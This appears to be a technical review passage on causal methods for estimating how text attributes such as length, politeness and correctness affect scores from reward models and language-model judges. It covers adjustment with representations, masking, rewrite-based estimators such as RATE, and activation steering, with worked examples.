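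The corrected rankings did not agree better with tests of ability. Correcting for formatting alone slightly lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks available for comparison, though none of the differences was statistically clear. Closer agreement would not have settled the matter either, because human preference differs from technical ability. The researchers conclude that they cannot tell from their data whether people favor the presentation itself or whether better models tend to present their answers well.

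They recommend that leaderboards show voters the same content with randomly varied formatting. This would require new human votes, and each voter would see only some of the versions. A benchmark with a language-model judge, such as AlpacaEval, could have the judge compare both versions of every answer, which would require little beyond producing them.

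## Adjusting for the rest of the text

Rendering the same content twice requires new texts and a working judge. Sometimes an analyst has neither, for example when a developer has withdrawn a model version and only a file of answers and scores remains. The analyst can then compare existing answers that differ in the attribute under study but are as similar as possible otherwise. To find them, the analyst summarises each text as a representation and matches texts whose representations are similar. The representation could be the proportions of a text's topics or an embedding, which is a list of several hundred numbers that a language model computes from the text. The analyst doesn't have to list the confounders in advance, provided that the representation contains them.

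### Regression, weighting and their combination

Once the texts have representations, there are three common ways to estimate an isolated effect. The earlier example of 100 answers shows how each works. Evaluator A rewards only correctness, and 80% of the long answers are correct, compared with 20% of the short ones. Suppose the representation records only correctness.

*Outcome regression* fits a model that predicts the score from the attribute and the representation. The analyst uses it to predict each answer's score twice, once as a long answer and once as a short one, and averages the differences. Under A, the model predicts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one at either length, so the estimated effect of length is 0.

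*Propensity weighting* weights each text using its propensity, which is the probability that a text with the same representation has the attribute. It doesn't require a model of the scores. Here, the propensity to be long is 0.8 for correct answers and 0.2 for wrong ones. Each long answer gets a weight of 1 divided by its propensity, and each short answer gets 1 divided by (1 − propensity).

| Answers | Number | Weight | Weighted number | Score from A |
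|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and correct | 40 | 1.25 | 50 | 1 |
| Long and wrong | 10 | 5 | 50 | 0 |
| Short and correct | 10 | 5 | 50 | 1 |
| Short and wrong | 40 | 1.25 | 50 | 0 |

After weighting, half of the long answers and half of the short ones are correct. Both groups average 0.5, so the original gap of 0.6 disappears.

A *doubly robust* estimator combines the two. It starts with the regression's predictions and uses the weights to correct their errors. If Z is 1 for texts with the attribute, Y is the score, m₁ and m₀ are the predicted scores with and without the attribute, and e is the propensity, then:

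effect = average of [m₁ − m₀ + Z(Y − m₁)/e − (1 − Z)(Y − m₀)/(1 − e)]

Suppose the regression leaves out correctness and predicts 0.8 for every long answer and 0.2 for every short one, so its own estimate is 0.6. With the right propensities, the two correction terms add up to −0.6 and bring the estimate back to 0. If the regression is right and the propensities are wrong, the prediction errors are all zero under A, so the estimate is again 0. The analyst therefore needs only one model to be right. But both models use the same representation, so if it omits a confounder, both will usually be wrong.

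All three estimators also need overlap. If no correct answer is short, the regression has to extrapolate to predict what a short correct answer would score. If 99% of correct answers are long, each short correct answer gets a weight of 100, and a few unusual scores can determine the result.

### How a rich representation destroys overlap

A detailed representation is the easiest way to include every confounder, but the more detailed it is, the more likely it is to reveal the attribute too. An embedding of the review "I loved this book" encodes that the review is about a book, which may be a confounder, and also that it is positive. If positive sentiment is the attribute under study, positive and negative reviews then have different embeddings, so there are no matching reviews to compare.

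Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, measure this problem by the lowest error rate, R, that any classifier could achieve when predicting the attribute from the representation. They prove that, for any a between 0 and 0.5:

share of texts with propensities between a and 1 − a ≤ R / a

If a text's propensity lies between a and 1 − a, even the best guess about its attribute is wrong with probability at least a. If a share s of the texts have propensities in that range, the overall error rate is therefore at least s × a.

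For example, if a classifier can tell long answers from short ones with an error of 1%, at most 10% of the answers (0.01 / 0.1) have propensities between 0.1 and 0.9. The other 90% or more have few counterparts of the other length. If the error is zero, every propensity is 0 or 1 and no answer has a counterpart. Collecting more texts of the same kind doesn't change these limits.

An analyst cannot observe R, but the error of any classifier on new texts is an upper bound for it. A low error therefore proves that overlap is poor, but a high error proves little, because a better classifier might have a lower one. The bound also depends on how rare the attribute is. If 2% of answers contain a citation, always guessing "no citation" gives an error of 2%, so at most 20% of the answers can have propensities between 0.1 and 0.9, whatever representation is used.

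A representation can also contain too little information. Neubrander and colleagues compare R with R*, the lowest error achievable from the true confounders alone. In the example of 100 answers, predicting length from correctness alone gives an error of 20%, so R* is 0.2. A representation with an error of 1% must contain information about length that does not come from correctness. If the error is 50%, the representation contains no information about correctness. Analysts cannot use R* as a target because in practice nobody knows its value.

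### Masking the words that define the attribute

Neubrander and colleagues propose removing the attribute from the text before computing the representation. This is simplest when a list of words defines the attribute, for example when a review counts as positive if it contains words such as "loved". The analyst deletes those words and computes the representation from the remaining text.

They prove that this preserves overlap if, among texts with the same confounders, the remaining text gives no further information about the attribute. Any propensity computed from the remaining text is then an average of the propensities given the confounders, so it stays within their range, which is 0.2 to 0.8 in the example of 100 answers. The theorem guarantees only overlap. If a deleted word also carried information about a confounder, that information is lost.

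To test deletion, the researchers simulated documents with 20 topics, two of which consisted of the words that defined the attribute. They set the true effect to 0.5 and ran 1,000 simulations. The table shows each estimator's average error and the share of documents with estimated propensities below 0.1 or above 0.9.

| Representation | Outcome regression | Weighting | Doubly robust | Extreme propensities |
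|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 topics | 0.019 | 0.090 | 0.020 | 99.98% |
| 18 topics, after deletion | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 1.7% |
| All 20 topics, after linear erasure | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.02% |

Without any adjustment, the error was also 0.110. Weighting with all 20 topics did little better, probably because the researchers raised propensities below 0.1 to 0.1 and lowered those above 0.9 to 0.9. When nearly every propensity is extreme, this gives almost all texts in a group the same weight.

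Regression with all 20 topics had an error of only 0.019, even though almost no documents had counterparts. The simulated outcomes were a linear function of the topics and the researchers fitted a linear model, so its predictions for missing combinations were roughly right. An analyst could not rely on real scores being linear in the topics, and the regression results would not show if these predictions were wrong.

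The researchers used LEACE, a linear erasure method that edits the text's representation, rather than the text itself, so that no linear classifier can predict a chosen attribute from it. This produced nearly perfect overlap but removed none of the bias. Confounders, by definition, help to predict the attribute, so erasing everything that predicts it also erases them. For linear models, this result is nearly guaranteed mathematically, because adjusting linearly for something uncorrelated with the attribute leaves the difference in means unchanged. A flexible model might recover some of the confounding from what LEACE leaves behind, but the simulation did not test this.

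Deleting words suits topic models, which ignore word order. For language models, Neubrander and colleagues replace each listed word with a neutral mask marker, so that the rest of the sentence stays intact. The markers can still reveal the attribute, for example if only the positive reviews contain listed words. They therefore train the network on masked text but apply it to the original text, expecting it not to use the listed words because it never learned to connect them with the attribute. The theorem does not apply to this version, and their bound for it depends on how much information about the attribute remains in the masked text, which nobody can measure.

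They also add a penalty during training whenever the network predicts a propensity below 0.1 or above 0.9. This makes the reported overlap harder to interpret, because a network trained to avoid extreme predictions will make few of them even if another classifier could still find the attribute in its representation. With masking and the penalty, 87% to 98% of propensities were between 0.1 and 0.9, compared with 16% to 27% for masking alone. Yet masking alone gave more accurate estimates in three of the four settings they simulated.

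### Learning the representation from the scores

Another approach is to represent the whole text using only the information that helps predict the score. If the attribute's signal in the text affects the score only by showing that the attribute is present, the representation can drop the rest of that signal.

Pryzant and colleagues' TextCause method adjusts for the rest of the text using DistilBERT, a small language model with 66 million parameters. The model learns to predict each text's outcome with and without the attribute, and the estimated effect is the average difference between the two predictions. TextCause is a form of outcome regression and uses no propensities.

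TextCause also deals with errors in the attribute's label. For example, a word list may miss polite texts that contain none of the listed words. TextCause trains a classifier on the existing labels and uses it to change some of the "not polite" labels to "polite". Pryzant and colleagues prove that the remaining errors shrink the estimated effect without reversing its sign, provided that the adjustment for the text is correct, the labels are better than chance, and the effect has the same sign for all texts. If 10% of the "polite" labels and 10% of the "not polite" labels are wrong, the estimate of a constant effect shrinks by 20%.

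TextCause was tested on Amazon reviews with simulated clicks. Across eight settings with true effects between 8 and 19 percentage points, it was off by 0.4 points on average, compared with 3.6 for an unadjusted comparison. However, the only confounder was whether the product was a CD, and TextCause was given that information separately from the text. These tests therefore provide little evidence about whether the method can find a confounder from the text alone. In a deliberately difficult setting, the true effect was −15 points, a comparison that adjusted only for the type of product gave +6.3, and TextCause gave +0.5. TextCause removed the misleading positive effect but would have led an analyst to conclude that there was no effect.

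TextCause requires that the text contain all the confounders, that readers perceive what writers intend, and that there be overlap, but it includes no check for overlap. The analyst can estimate the labels' accuracy by having people label a sample. This is worth doing because all the estimates in the simulations became unreliable when accuracy fell below about 80%.

### Adjusting for two predicted scores

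Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, reduce the representation to two numbers, the predicted outcome with the attribute and the predicted outcome without it. They prove that adjusting for these two numbers is enough to identify the isolated effect, averaged over the texts that have the attribute. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a language model to predict both outcomes for every text, making each prediction with a model that did not train on that text.
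2. Estimate each text's propensity from its two predictions alone.
3. Combine the predictions and propensities in a doubly robust estimator.

Under evaluator A, a correct answer would score 1 at either length and a wrong one would score 0, so the pairs of predictions are (1, 1) for correct answers and (0, 0) for wrong ones. These pairs separate the answers by correctness without anyone having labelled it. They don't reveal length, and each group still contains both long and short answers. Under evaluator B, which rewards only length, every answer has the same pair, 1 if long and 0 if short. There is no confounding to adjust for in this case, and a simple comparison gives the correct value of 1.

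In the first step, the model has to predict what each short answer would have scored if it were long, since no answer is both. This is difficult because the part of the network that makes the prediction was trained only on long answers. If it responds to a short answer's length in some unexpected way, its prediction will be wrong, and it may still be possible to infer length from the pair of predictions.

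Gui and Veitch tested the method on about 10,700 Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes and a true effect of either 0 or 1. As in the TextCause simulation, the confounder was whether the product was a CD. The average error in their eight settings ranged from 0.002 to 0.114, compared with 0.076 to 0.563 when they used only the predicted outcomes. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in only 57% to 87% of simulations, compared with 0% to 2% for outcome regression with a simple estimate of uncertainty. Gui and Veitch suggest that the predictions were still not accurate enough and that a stronger language model might help.

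The theorem assumes that words that only signal the attribute affect the outcome solely through the perceived attribute. An evaluator may violate this assumption, for example by rewarding the word "please" separately from politeness, and scores for existing texts cannot rule that out. The analyst can check overlap by examining the propensities from the second step, but the reliability of this check depends on how accurate the underlying predictions are.

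Both methods have also produced estimates for real complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The outcome was whether the company responded within 15 days. Pryzant and colleagues estimated that politeness raised the chance of a timely response by 3.0 percentage points before adjustment and by 10.3 with TextCause. Gui and Veitch prepared the data the same way and estimated effects of −3.8 points before adjustment and +20.0 after.

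The difference between the unadjusted figures is surprising, because they involve no language model. Neubrander and colleagues mention that the published TextCause code subtracts in the reverse of the usual order, but it is unclear whether this affected the published results. Reversing the signs of the TextCause figures would make the unadjusted figures similar, but the adjusted ones would then have opposite signs. Either way, the studies' agreement that politeness helps is not strong confirmation.

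### A comparison on the same reviews

Neubrander and colleagues compared masking with both methods on reviews of about 13,500 health and personal care products. The attribute was whether a product's reviews used words from a positive or a negative list. They simulated outcomes from this attribute and from confounders such as product type. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) over 100 simulations for yes-or-no and continuous outcomes.

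| Method | Yes or no, weak confounding | Yes or no, strong confounding | Continuous, weak confounding | Continuous, strong confounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 1.06 |
| TextCause | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Two predicted scores, texts with extreme propensities dropped | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Two predicted scores, extreme propensities capped | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
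| Masking and penalty | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Penalty without masking | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

TextCause, which did not receive the confounders separately in this test, did no better than an unadjusted comparison for the yes-or-no outcomes. The method based on two predicted scores did better with continuous outcomes, but only 2% to 6% of its propensities were between 0.1 and 0.9, so the predicted scores revealed the attribute. Masking had the lowest or nearly the lowest error throughout.

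The test suits masking in two ways. A fixed list of words defined the attribute exactly, and the researchers extracted the confounders from the masked text, so masking could not remove them. They also estimated the propensities for Gui and Veitch's method with a random forest, which easily produces values of exactly 0 or 1. Gui and Veitch used a different model and found that the choice of model matters in samples of realistic size. The ranking may therefore change for other attributes or with better tuning.

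### Using the internal representation of the model that wrote the text

TextCause and Gui and Veitch's method must both learn a representation from the texts being analyzed. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, by Kosuke Imai and Kentaro Nakamura, instead uses the internal state of the language model that generated the text. If the model always produces the same text from the same internal state, that state must contain everything in the text, including all the confounders. For existing texts, the analyst can prompt an open model to repeat each one exactly and record the model's internal state, so the method can also be used on answers from closed chatbots.

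The full internal state also reveals the attribute, so adjusting for it directly would eliminate overlap. Imai and Nakamura train a network to compress the state into a smaller summary that predicts the outcome with and without the attribute. They then estimate propensities from that summary and compute a doubly robust estimate.

Their main assumption is separability, which means that the confounders must not determine the attribute and that changing the attribute must not automatically change the confounders. Military service in a politician's biography plausibly meets this condition, because a writer can add it without changing the politician's education. Detail and length are not separable in this sense, because adding facts to a text also makes it longer.

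The researchers suggest checking for propensities close to 0 or 1, which are a sign that the confounders determine the attribute. To test whether the attribute can change independently, they also suggest having a person or a language model rewrite the texts to change only the attribute, then checking whether the evaluator's scores for the rewritten texts give a similar estimate. This works only if the evaluator is still available and the analyst trusts the rewriting.

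Imai and Nakamura compared their method with those of Pryzant and colleagues and Gui and Veitch in simulations that used 4,000 biographies of politicians, all written by Llama 3. They report that their method had smaller errors and that its confidence intervals contained the true effect about as often as intended. However, they use only the internal state at a text's last word or word fragment, which may not contain everything in a long answer, and the compression step can lose more. The guarantee that no confounder is missing is therefore weaker in practice than in theory.

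An analyst with access to a reward model's weights could apply the same idea to the evaluator itself. A reward model usually calculates its score from its final internal state, so that state contains everything that affects the score. Overlap would remain a problem, because an evaluator that rewards length must represent length in some form.

### Whether the network should predict the attribute

These studies disagree about how to train the network. Gui and Veitch train theirs to predict the attribute as well as the outcome, so that it doesn't discard confounders. Imai and Nakamura object that a summary good enough for this purpose contains all the text's information about the attribute. Since the text determines the attribute, overlap fails. Neubrander and colleagues attribute the poor results of TextCause to the fact that it doesn't learn to predict the attribute, so its training does little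 to preserve confounders that affect the outcome only weakly.

Both arguments can be right. Predicting the attribute does less harm after masking, because the words that define it are no longer in the network's input. Without masking, predicting only the outcome is safer, if there are enough data to learn the confounders that way.

Learning from outcomes alone is easier with an evaluator than with human readers. A person's reaction to a text depends on mood, experience and much else, so a confounder's effect can be hard to detect in a few thousand responses. An evaluator's scores are much less noisy, and if the evaluator is still available, it can score as many more texts as the analyst can find. The published tests use simulated outcomes, complaints and survey responses, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

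### Estimating how much a missing feature could matter

No method can confirm that a representation contains every confounder. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* offers a way to calculate how wrong an estimate could be if something is missing. It uses a doubly robust estimator that works with any representation, and limits the error from omitted features by:

|estimate − true effect| ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D

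The data determine σ, the typical error in predicting scores from the attribute and the representation, and ν, the typical size of the weights. A detailed representation usually lowers σ and raises ν, because it predicts the score better but leaves fewer comparable texts. The analyst has to supply C_Y and C_D, which describe how strongly the missing features relate to the score and to the attribute, respectively. C_Y² is the share of the remaining variation in scores that the missing features would explain, and C_D² is the proportion by which including them would raise the average squared weight.

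Suppose an analyst of evaluator A has recorded only length and estimates its effect as 0.6. The predictions are 0.8 for long answers and 0.2 for short ones, so σ is 0.4. Half of the answers are long, so every weight has size 2, and ν is 2. Correctness would explain all the remaining variation, so C_Y is 1. Including correctness would raise the average squared weight from 4 to 6.25, an increase of 56%, so C_D is 0.75. The largest possible error is then 0.4 × 2 × 1 × 0.75 = 0.6. The true effect must therefore lie between 0 and 1.2, and in this case it is 0.

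An analyst who has not recorded correctness doesn't know C_Y and C_D but can calculate how large their product would have to be before the effect could be zero. The paper divides the size of the estimate by σ × ν and calls the result the robustness value. Here it is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, so the effect must be positive if the product of C_Y and C_D is below 0.75. To judge whether a product of at least 0.75 is plausible, the analyst can remove known features from the representation and calculate C_Y and C_D for each omission.

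The paper first tested the estimator on Amazon reviews with simulated helpfulness votes that depended on ten categories of words. As the number of categories in the representation increased from two to nine, the estimates moved toward the true effects and the robustness values rose. Overlap worsened slightly, but the better predictions more than compensated.

The second test used Reddit posts by people who had taken one of two weight-loss drugs, with a clinical trial as the benchmark. The researchers tried representations including word categories, embeddings, and attributes extracted by a language model. Every confidence interval contained both the trial's result and zero, so the test could not establish which representation was best. One embedding, MPNet, had by far the largest value of ν², a sign of poor overlap. For some representations, the estimate of ν² was negative, which is impossible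 for an average of squares and shows that the diagnostic can be unreliable.

For one representation based on word categories, the researchers also deleted drug names, body weights and words such as "gain" and "loss" from the posts. Even an omission as strong as this one would not have made the estimate negative, ignoring sampling error. This comparison is useful when the missing features resemble the deleted ones, but it cannot be used to measure the strength of a confounder that no version of the representation contained.

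The value of σ is more informative for a language-model evaluator than for human readers. Human readers disagree, so σ stays well above zero even with a perfect representation. If an evaluator gives nearly the same score each time it reads a text, most of the remaining error must come from features that the representation or the prediction model does not capture.

### Which attributes an analyst can mask

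Masking worked well for lists of positive and negative words. Of the attributes that matter most for evaluators, politeness is the most similar, because an analyst can mask "please", "thank you" and common softening phrases. In their study of complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, Neubrander and colleagues masked words expressing hedging or certainty. In the unadjusted comparison, hedging appeared to lower the chance of a timely response by 3.3 percentage points. After masking and adjustment, the estimate was −0.6 points, with an interval from −3.5 to 2.3. But a sentence can be polite without using any listed word. The analyst can either define politeness by the list, which narrows the question, or accept that some politeness remains visible after masking.

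If there is no list, Neubrander and colleagues suggest using the penalty alone. This gave smaller errors than no adjustment in their simulations, but the attribute they simulated was defined by a list, so the penalty alone is untested on attributes without one.

Masking particular words can't hide a text's length, because every word contributes to it. Replacing words with markers leaves the length unchanged, and deleting a few hardly alters it. Describing an answer by its topic proportions can hide its length, because a long and a short answer on the same subjects may have the same proportions. But this also hides the number of facts in the answer, which is a confounder. A summary that lists the facts would include this confounder but would largely reveal the length. Cutting every text to its first 100 words hides the length of answers longer than that, but also hides any mistakes after the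 cut.

The detail in an answer consists of its names, numbers, examples and explanations. Masking them would also remove most of what makes the answer correct or incorrect. Overlap might then be good, but the representation would no longer capture correctness, the most important confounder.

No list of words can define correctness, because whether an answer is correct depends on the question and on facts outside the text. For example, "Canberra" is correct in an answer about the capital of Australia but wrong in one about the capital of New Zealand.

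This is less of a problem when the attribute under study is correctness. Representations from a small model such as DistilBERT often don't distinguish correct answers from plausible wrong ones, so the two groups may overlap substantially. A stronger model's representations would contain more information about correctness and leave less overlap.

The difficulty is greater when an analyst studies the effect of length and correctness is the confounder. The representation then has to record whether each answer is correct, which a small model cannot do if it lacks the relevant knowledge. The evaluator may well have that knowledge and use it in scoring, in which case adjusting for the small model's representation would leave much of the reward for correctness in the estimated effect of length. The analyst can label each answer's correctness and add the label to the representation, as Neubrander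 and colleagues' method allows for any recorded variable. But someone then has to name the confounder and measure it accurately, which the representation was supposed to make unnecessary.

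## Rewriting a text to change one attribute

Adjustment works only if the representation contains the confounders. When the evaluator is still available, the analyst can instead edit a text and have the evaluator score both versions. The two versions share a question, a subject and most of their wording, and anything the edit leaves unchanged can't explain a difference in their scores, even if the analyst never thought of it. For example, the analyst can compare scores for the same content written at two levels of verbosity.

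In the earlier notation, Y(z, b) is the average score of a text with attribute value z and other content b. Suppose an edit adds the attribute but also changes the other content from b to b′. The score then changes by:

Y(1, b′) − Y(0, b) = [Y(1, b) − Y(0, b)] + [Y(1, b′) − Y(1, b)]

The first bracket is the isolated effect for this text, and the second is the side effect of the edit. If the edit changes nothing else that the evaluator rewards, the second bracket is zero, and the average change over many texts is the isolated effect averaged over the other content in those texts.

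Evaluator A rewards only correctness. If an editor lengthens correct answers and introduces an error into one in ten of them, their average score falls by 0.1, and A appears to penalise length. The original collection's correlation between length and correctness no longer matters, but the editor's errors have created a new one.

The cancellation also helps with panels of judges. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) models judges' scores as a mixture of quality and a nuisance such as verbosity, and proves that even unlimited scores cannot show whether the judges' agreement reflects quality or the nuisance. If a rewrite leaves quality unchanged, the change in scores comes only from the nuisance and noise. Shin and Sala used such changes to reweight panels of small judges, and predicted human labels better than the competing methods on 11 of 12 datasets. This suggests that the rewrites mostly left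 quality unchanged, although Shin and Sala also used labelled data to choose which kinds of rewrite to keep.

### Rewriting twice

Language models rarely change one attribute and nothing else. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever attribute they had asked it to change. A comparison of the original with the rewrite then includes the effect of the corrections. RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) avoids this by comparing two rewrites:

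1. Label each response according to whether it has the attribute.
2. Have a language model rewrite the response to reverse the attribute and change nothing else.
3. Have the model rewrite the result to restore the attribute's original value.
4. Have the evaluator score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the one without the attribute from the score of the one with it.
5. Average these differences over all responses.

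If R is the evaluator's score and Re(y, w) is a rewrite of response y that gives the attribute the value w, the difference for each response is:

originally with the attribute: R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

originally without it: R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

Neither formula uses the original response's score. The average over the first group estimates the attribute's isolated effect among responses that have it, and the average over the second estimates the effect among responses that lack it. Weighting the two averages by group size gives the effect for the whole collection.

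One of the paper's examples is an answer about why people shake their limbs after stretching. GPT-4o lengthened the answer, then shortened the longer version, and a reward model called ArmoRM scored all three.

| Version | Approximate words | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 0.113 |
| Lengthened | 120 | 0.127 |
| Shortened again | 55 | 0.138 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that length raises the reward by 0.013. RATE compares the two rewrites and finds that length lowers it by 0.011. The shortest version scored highest, so rewriting probably improved the answer in some way unrelated to length.

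### When the side effects cancel

Reber and colleagues divide a response's other content into a part Z that rewriting never changes, such as its language, and a part ξ that rewriting may change, such as its grammar. They prove that RATE is unbiased under two assumptions:

1. *Side effects do not depend on direction.* After any rewrite, ξ follows the same distribution, whether the rewrite added the attribute or removed it.
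2. *Side effects add to the reward separately.* The reward is the sum of one term that depends on the attribute and Z and another that depends on ξ.

The expected reward is then f(1, Z) + E[g(ξ)] for the rewrite with the attribute and f(0, Z) + E[g(ξ)] for the one without it. Subtracting the second from the first cancels E[g(ξ)] and leaves f(1, Z) − f(0, Z), the isolated effect. Reber and colleagues present these conditions as sufficient and do not claim that they usually hold.

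The first assumption also requires a second rewrite to have no more side effects than a first. Suppose that every rewrite loses one fact, worth 0.1 points, and that the true effect of the attribute is 0.3. For responses that originally had the attribute, the version with the attribute has been rewritten twice and the version without it once, so RATE gives 0.2. For the other responses, it gives 0.4. The errors cancel in the overall average if the groups are equally large, but the estimate for each group is wrong. A gap between the two estimates can therefore indicate that the assumption fails, though the attribute may also matter more for one group.

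### Tests of RATE

Reber and colleagues first tested RATE on film reviews, using an attribute that should not matter: whether a review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that started with one. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o changed its opening and corrected the typos, which raised the score to −5.6, and restoring the vowel left the score at −5.6. A single rewrite makes the vowel appear to lower the score by 2 points, while RATE, which compares the two rewrites, gives an effect of 0. Across all the reviews, the unadjusted and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, but the RATE estimate stayed close to zero.

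The second test measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, which should respond to sentiment alone. The researchers selected samples of about 9,100 reviews, each with a stronger correlation between length and positive sentiment than the one before. The last sample contained only 4,574 long positive reviews and 4,574 short negative ones, so the original scores could not separate the effect of length from that of sentiment. RATE still gave an effect near zero because rewriting supplied the missing short positive and long negative reviews. The single-rewrite estimate was also small, but it became more negative as the correlation increased.

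In a third test, the researchers varied the correlation between helpfulness and complexity. RATE's estimate of the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores stayed nearly constant, while the unadjusted estimate rose. The true effect was unknown, so this test shows that RATE's estimate is stable but not that it is accurate.

Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to several leading reward models of 2024. The unadjusted comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They conclude that the apparent preference for length may mostly come from the texts used to measure it. The developers of one model had trained it to correct several biases of an earlier model, including a preference for length. RATE showed less improvement on length than the unadjusted comparison did, and its estimates suggested that the new model might penalise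 complexity. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice for RATE cost only about $60.

### Side effects that depend on the direction of the edit

RATE's first assumption fails when adding an attribute has different side effects from removing it. If side effects add *a* points to texts rewritten to have the attribute and *b* points to texts rewritten to lack it, RATE's estimate equals the true effect plus *a* − *b*.

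One of the paper's samples shows how this can happen with correctness. The original answer listed what a criminal justice degree can do for a student. Asked to make the sentiment negative, GPT-4o turned it into a list of what the degree cannot do, and the reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039. Making the sentiment positive again restored the original meaning, and the reward rose to 0.109. Under RATE, the 0.070 difference between the two rewrites counts as the effect of sentiment, although the negative version is probably also false. A second rewrite cannot remove this side effect, because it occurs only when the sentiment changes from positive to negative.

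Removing an attribute can also destroy information that a later rewrite cannot recover. A helpful summary of treatments for anxiety scored 0.164. GPT-4o's unhelpful version, "There are pills and talking", scored 0.047. When asked to make that version helpful again, GPT-4o produced a request for more details from the user, which scored 0.040. RATE, which compares the two rewrites, would estimate that helpfulness lowers the reward by 0.007. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an increase of 0.117, which is the better estimate here because the second rewrite restored neither the information nor the helpfulness.

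This case is from a random sample that includes seven originally helpful answers. Across the seven, the single-rewrite effect averages 0.038 and the RATE effect is almost exactly zero. Seven answers are too few to estimate the size of the problem, but lost information may explain part of RATE's low estimates for helpfulness. The same could happen with length, because shortening an answer may remove facts, and a model that then lengthens it without access to those facts can only add padding or invent new ones.

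The instructions for adding an attribute can also differ from those for removing it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of biases in preference models, used one prompt to make an answer more agreeable to the user and another to reverse the change. The first prompt contains suggestions to validate the user's perspective and mirror their language, while the second contains an instruction to remove such language. Removing sentences can also remove useful content, but adding sentences does not.

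Another approach is to start with unrewritten answers and test both adding and removing an attribute. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to suggest which behaviors explain why a reward model scored one answer above another. To check a suggestion, they added the behavior to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its reward, and removed it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its reward. For one reward model, 65% of the suggestions from their best explainer passed the first test, 59% passed the second and 48% passed both.

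Suppose the behavior is worth τ points and rewriting adds s points whether the edit adds or removes the behavior. Adding the behavior then changes the reward by τ + s, and removing it changes the reward by −τ + s. A suggestion passes both tests only if τ > |s|, so a rewrite's general polish cannot make it pass both, but false statements that appear only when the behavior is absent could.

### Steering the model that writes the text

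Instead of asking for an attribute in words, an analyst can change the internal state of the model that writes the text. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses this state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as insults or Marxism. If a is the model's internal state while it processes one word or word fragment, and v is the direction that the autoencoder assigns to a feature, steering replaces a with:

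a′ = a + α‖a‖v

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a, which keeps the change in proportion to the state, and α sets the strength.

*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) used steering to produce texts for experiments. Three open language models replied to council-meeting remarks, political advertisements and Reddit comments at 25 steering strengths, producing 607,500 replies in total. Replies to the same prompt were written separately, so they can differ in more ways than an original and its edit.

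Examples of unintended changes are easy to find. In one, a resident asks the council to ban leaf blowers. Without steering, the reply thanks the resident and supports the ban. With mild steering toward insults, it is still polite but opposes the ban. With strong steering, it insults the resident and is barely coherent. An evaluator that gave the last reply a low score could be responding to the insults, the opposition or the poor writing. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) mentions a similar problem in earlier experiments with GPT-2-XL, where steering the gender of people in biographies also changed their professions.

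Feldman and colleagues compared replies in which the feature was strong with replies to the same prompts in which it was weak. This controls for differences between prompts but not for the side effects of steering. Adjusting for an embedding of each reply might control for those side effects too, but the embedding predicts almost perfectly whether the feature is strong, so overlap fails.

Their correction, residualisation, removes information about the feature from the embedding before the adjustment. They predict each number in the embedding from the feature's presence and keep only the prediction error. A simpler version drops the embedding's first principal component, the direction in which the replies vary most, because it contained much of the information about the feature. They tested both versions on simulated outcomes with a true average effect of 5. The table shows the average size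 of the bias for features that responded well to steering.

| Model that wrote the replies | Full embedding | Residualised embedding | First component dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.25 | 1.22 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.89 | 1.44 | 1.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.08 | 1.58 | 1.13 |

Estimates using the full embedding missed most of the effect because the estimator relies on variation in the feature that the embedding does not predict, and almost none remained. Residualising restored that variation but was unreliable for features that responded poorly to steering. For those features, its average bias for Qwen reached 379, compared with 1.78 for the full embedding and 0.80 for dropping the first component.

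These simulations do not show that residualisation removes the side effects of steering. Feldman and colleagues calculated the outcomes from the residualised embedding, so any side effect that residualisation deletes could not have influenced those outcomes, although it could influence real scores. Suppose steering toward insults also makes replies oppose the ban, and the evaluator penalises opposition. Residualising deletes the average difference in opposition between the groups from the embedding, so the adjustment cannot correct for that difference. Linear erasure failed for the same reason in the simulations by Neubrander and colleagues.

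The paper also proves that the bias is at most 2Lδ, where δ measures how much the other content of the two groups still differs after adjustment, and L measures how strongly the outcome can respond to such a difference. This bound holds for any adjustment, but to estimate δ, an analyst has to know which content matters.

### Combining several impure edits

An analyst who cannot produce a pure edit may still be able to combine impure ones, provided that they are impure in different ways. Suppose the analyst measures how much each type of edit shifts every attribute that matters, and the effects of the attributes add up. If S_ek is the average shift in attribute k from edit e, and β_k is the effect of one unit of that attribute, the average score change from edit e is:

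d_e = S_e1 β₁ + S_e2 β₂ + … + S_eK β_K

Each edit gives one equation. For example, one edit adds facts, which also takes more words, and another adds words without facts:

| Edit | Shift in detail | Shift in length | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add facts | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Add words only | 0 | 1 | −0.1 |

The second row gives an effect of −0.1 for length. Substituting this into the first gives 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 for detail. Neither edit changes only detail, but together they identify its effect.

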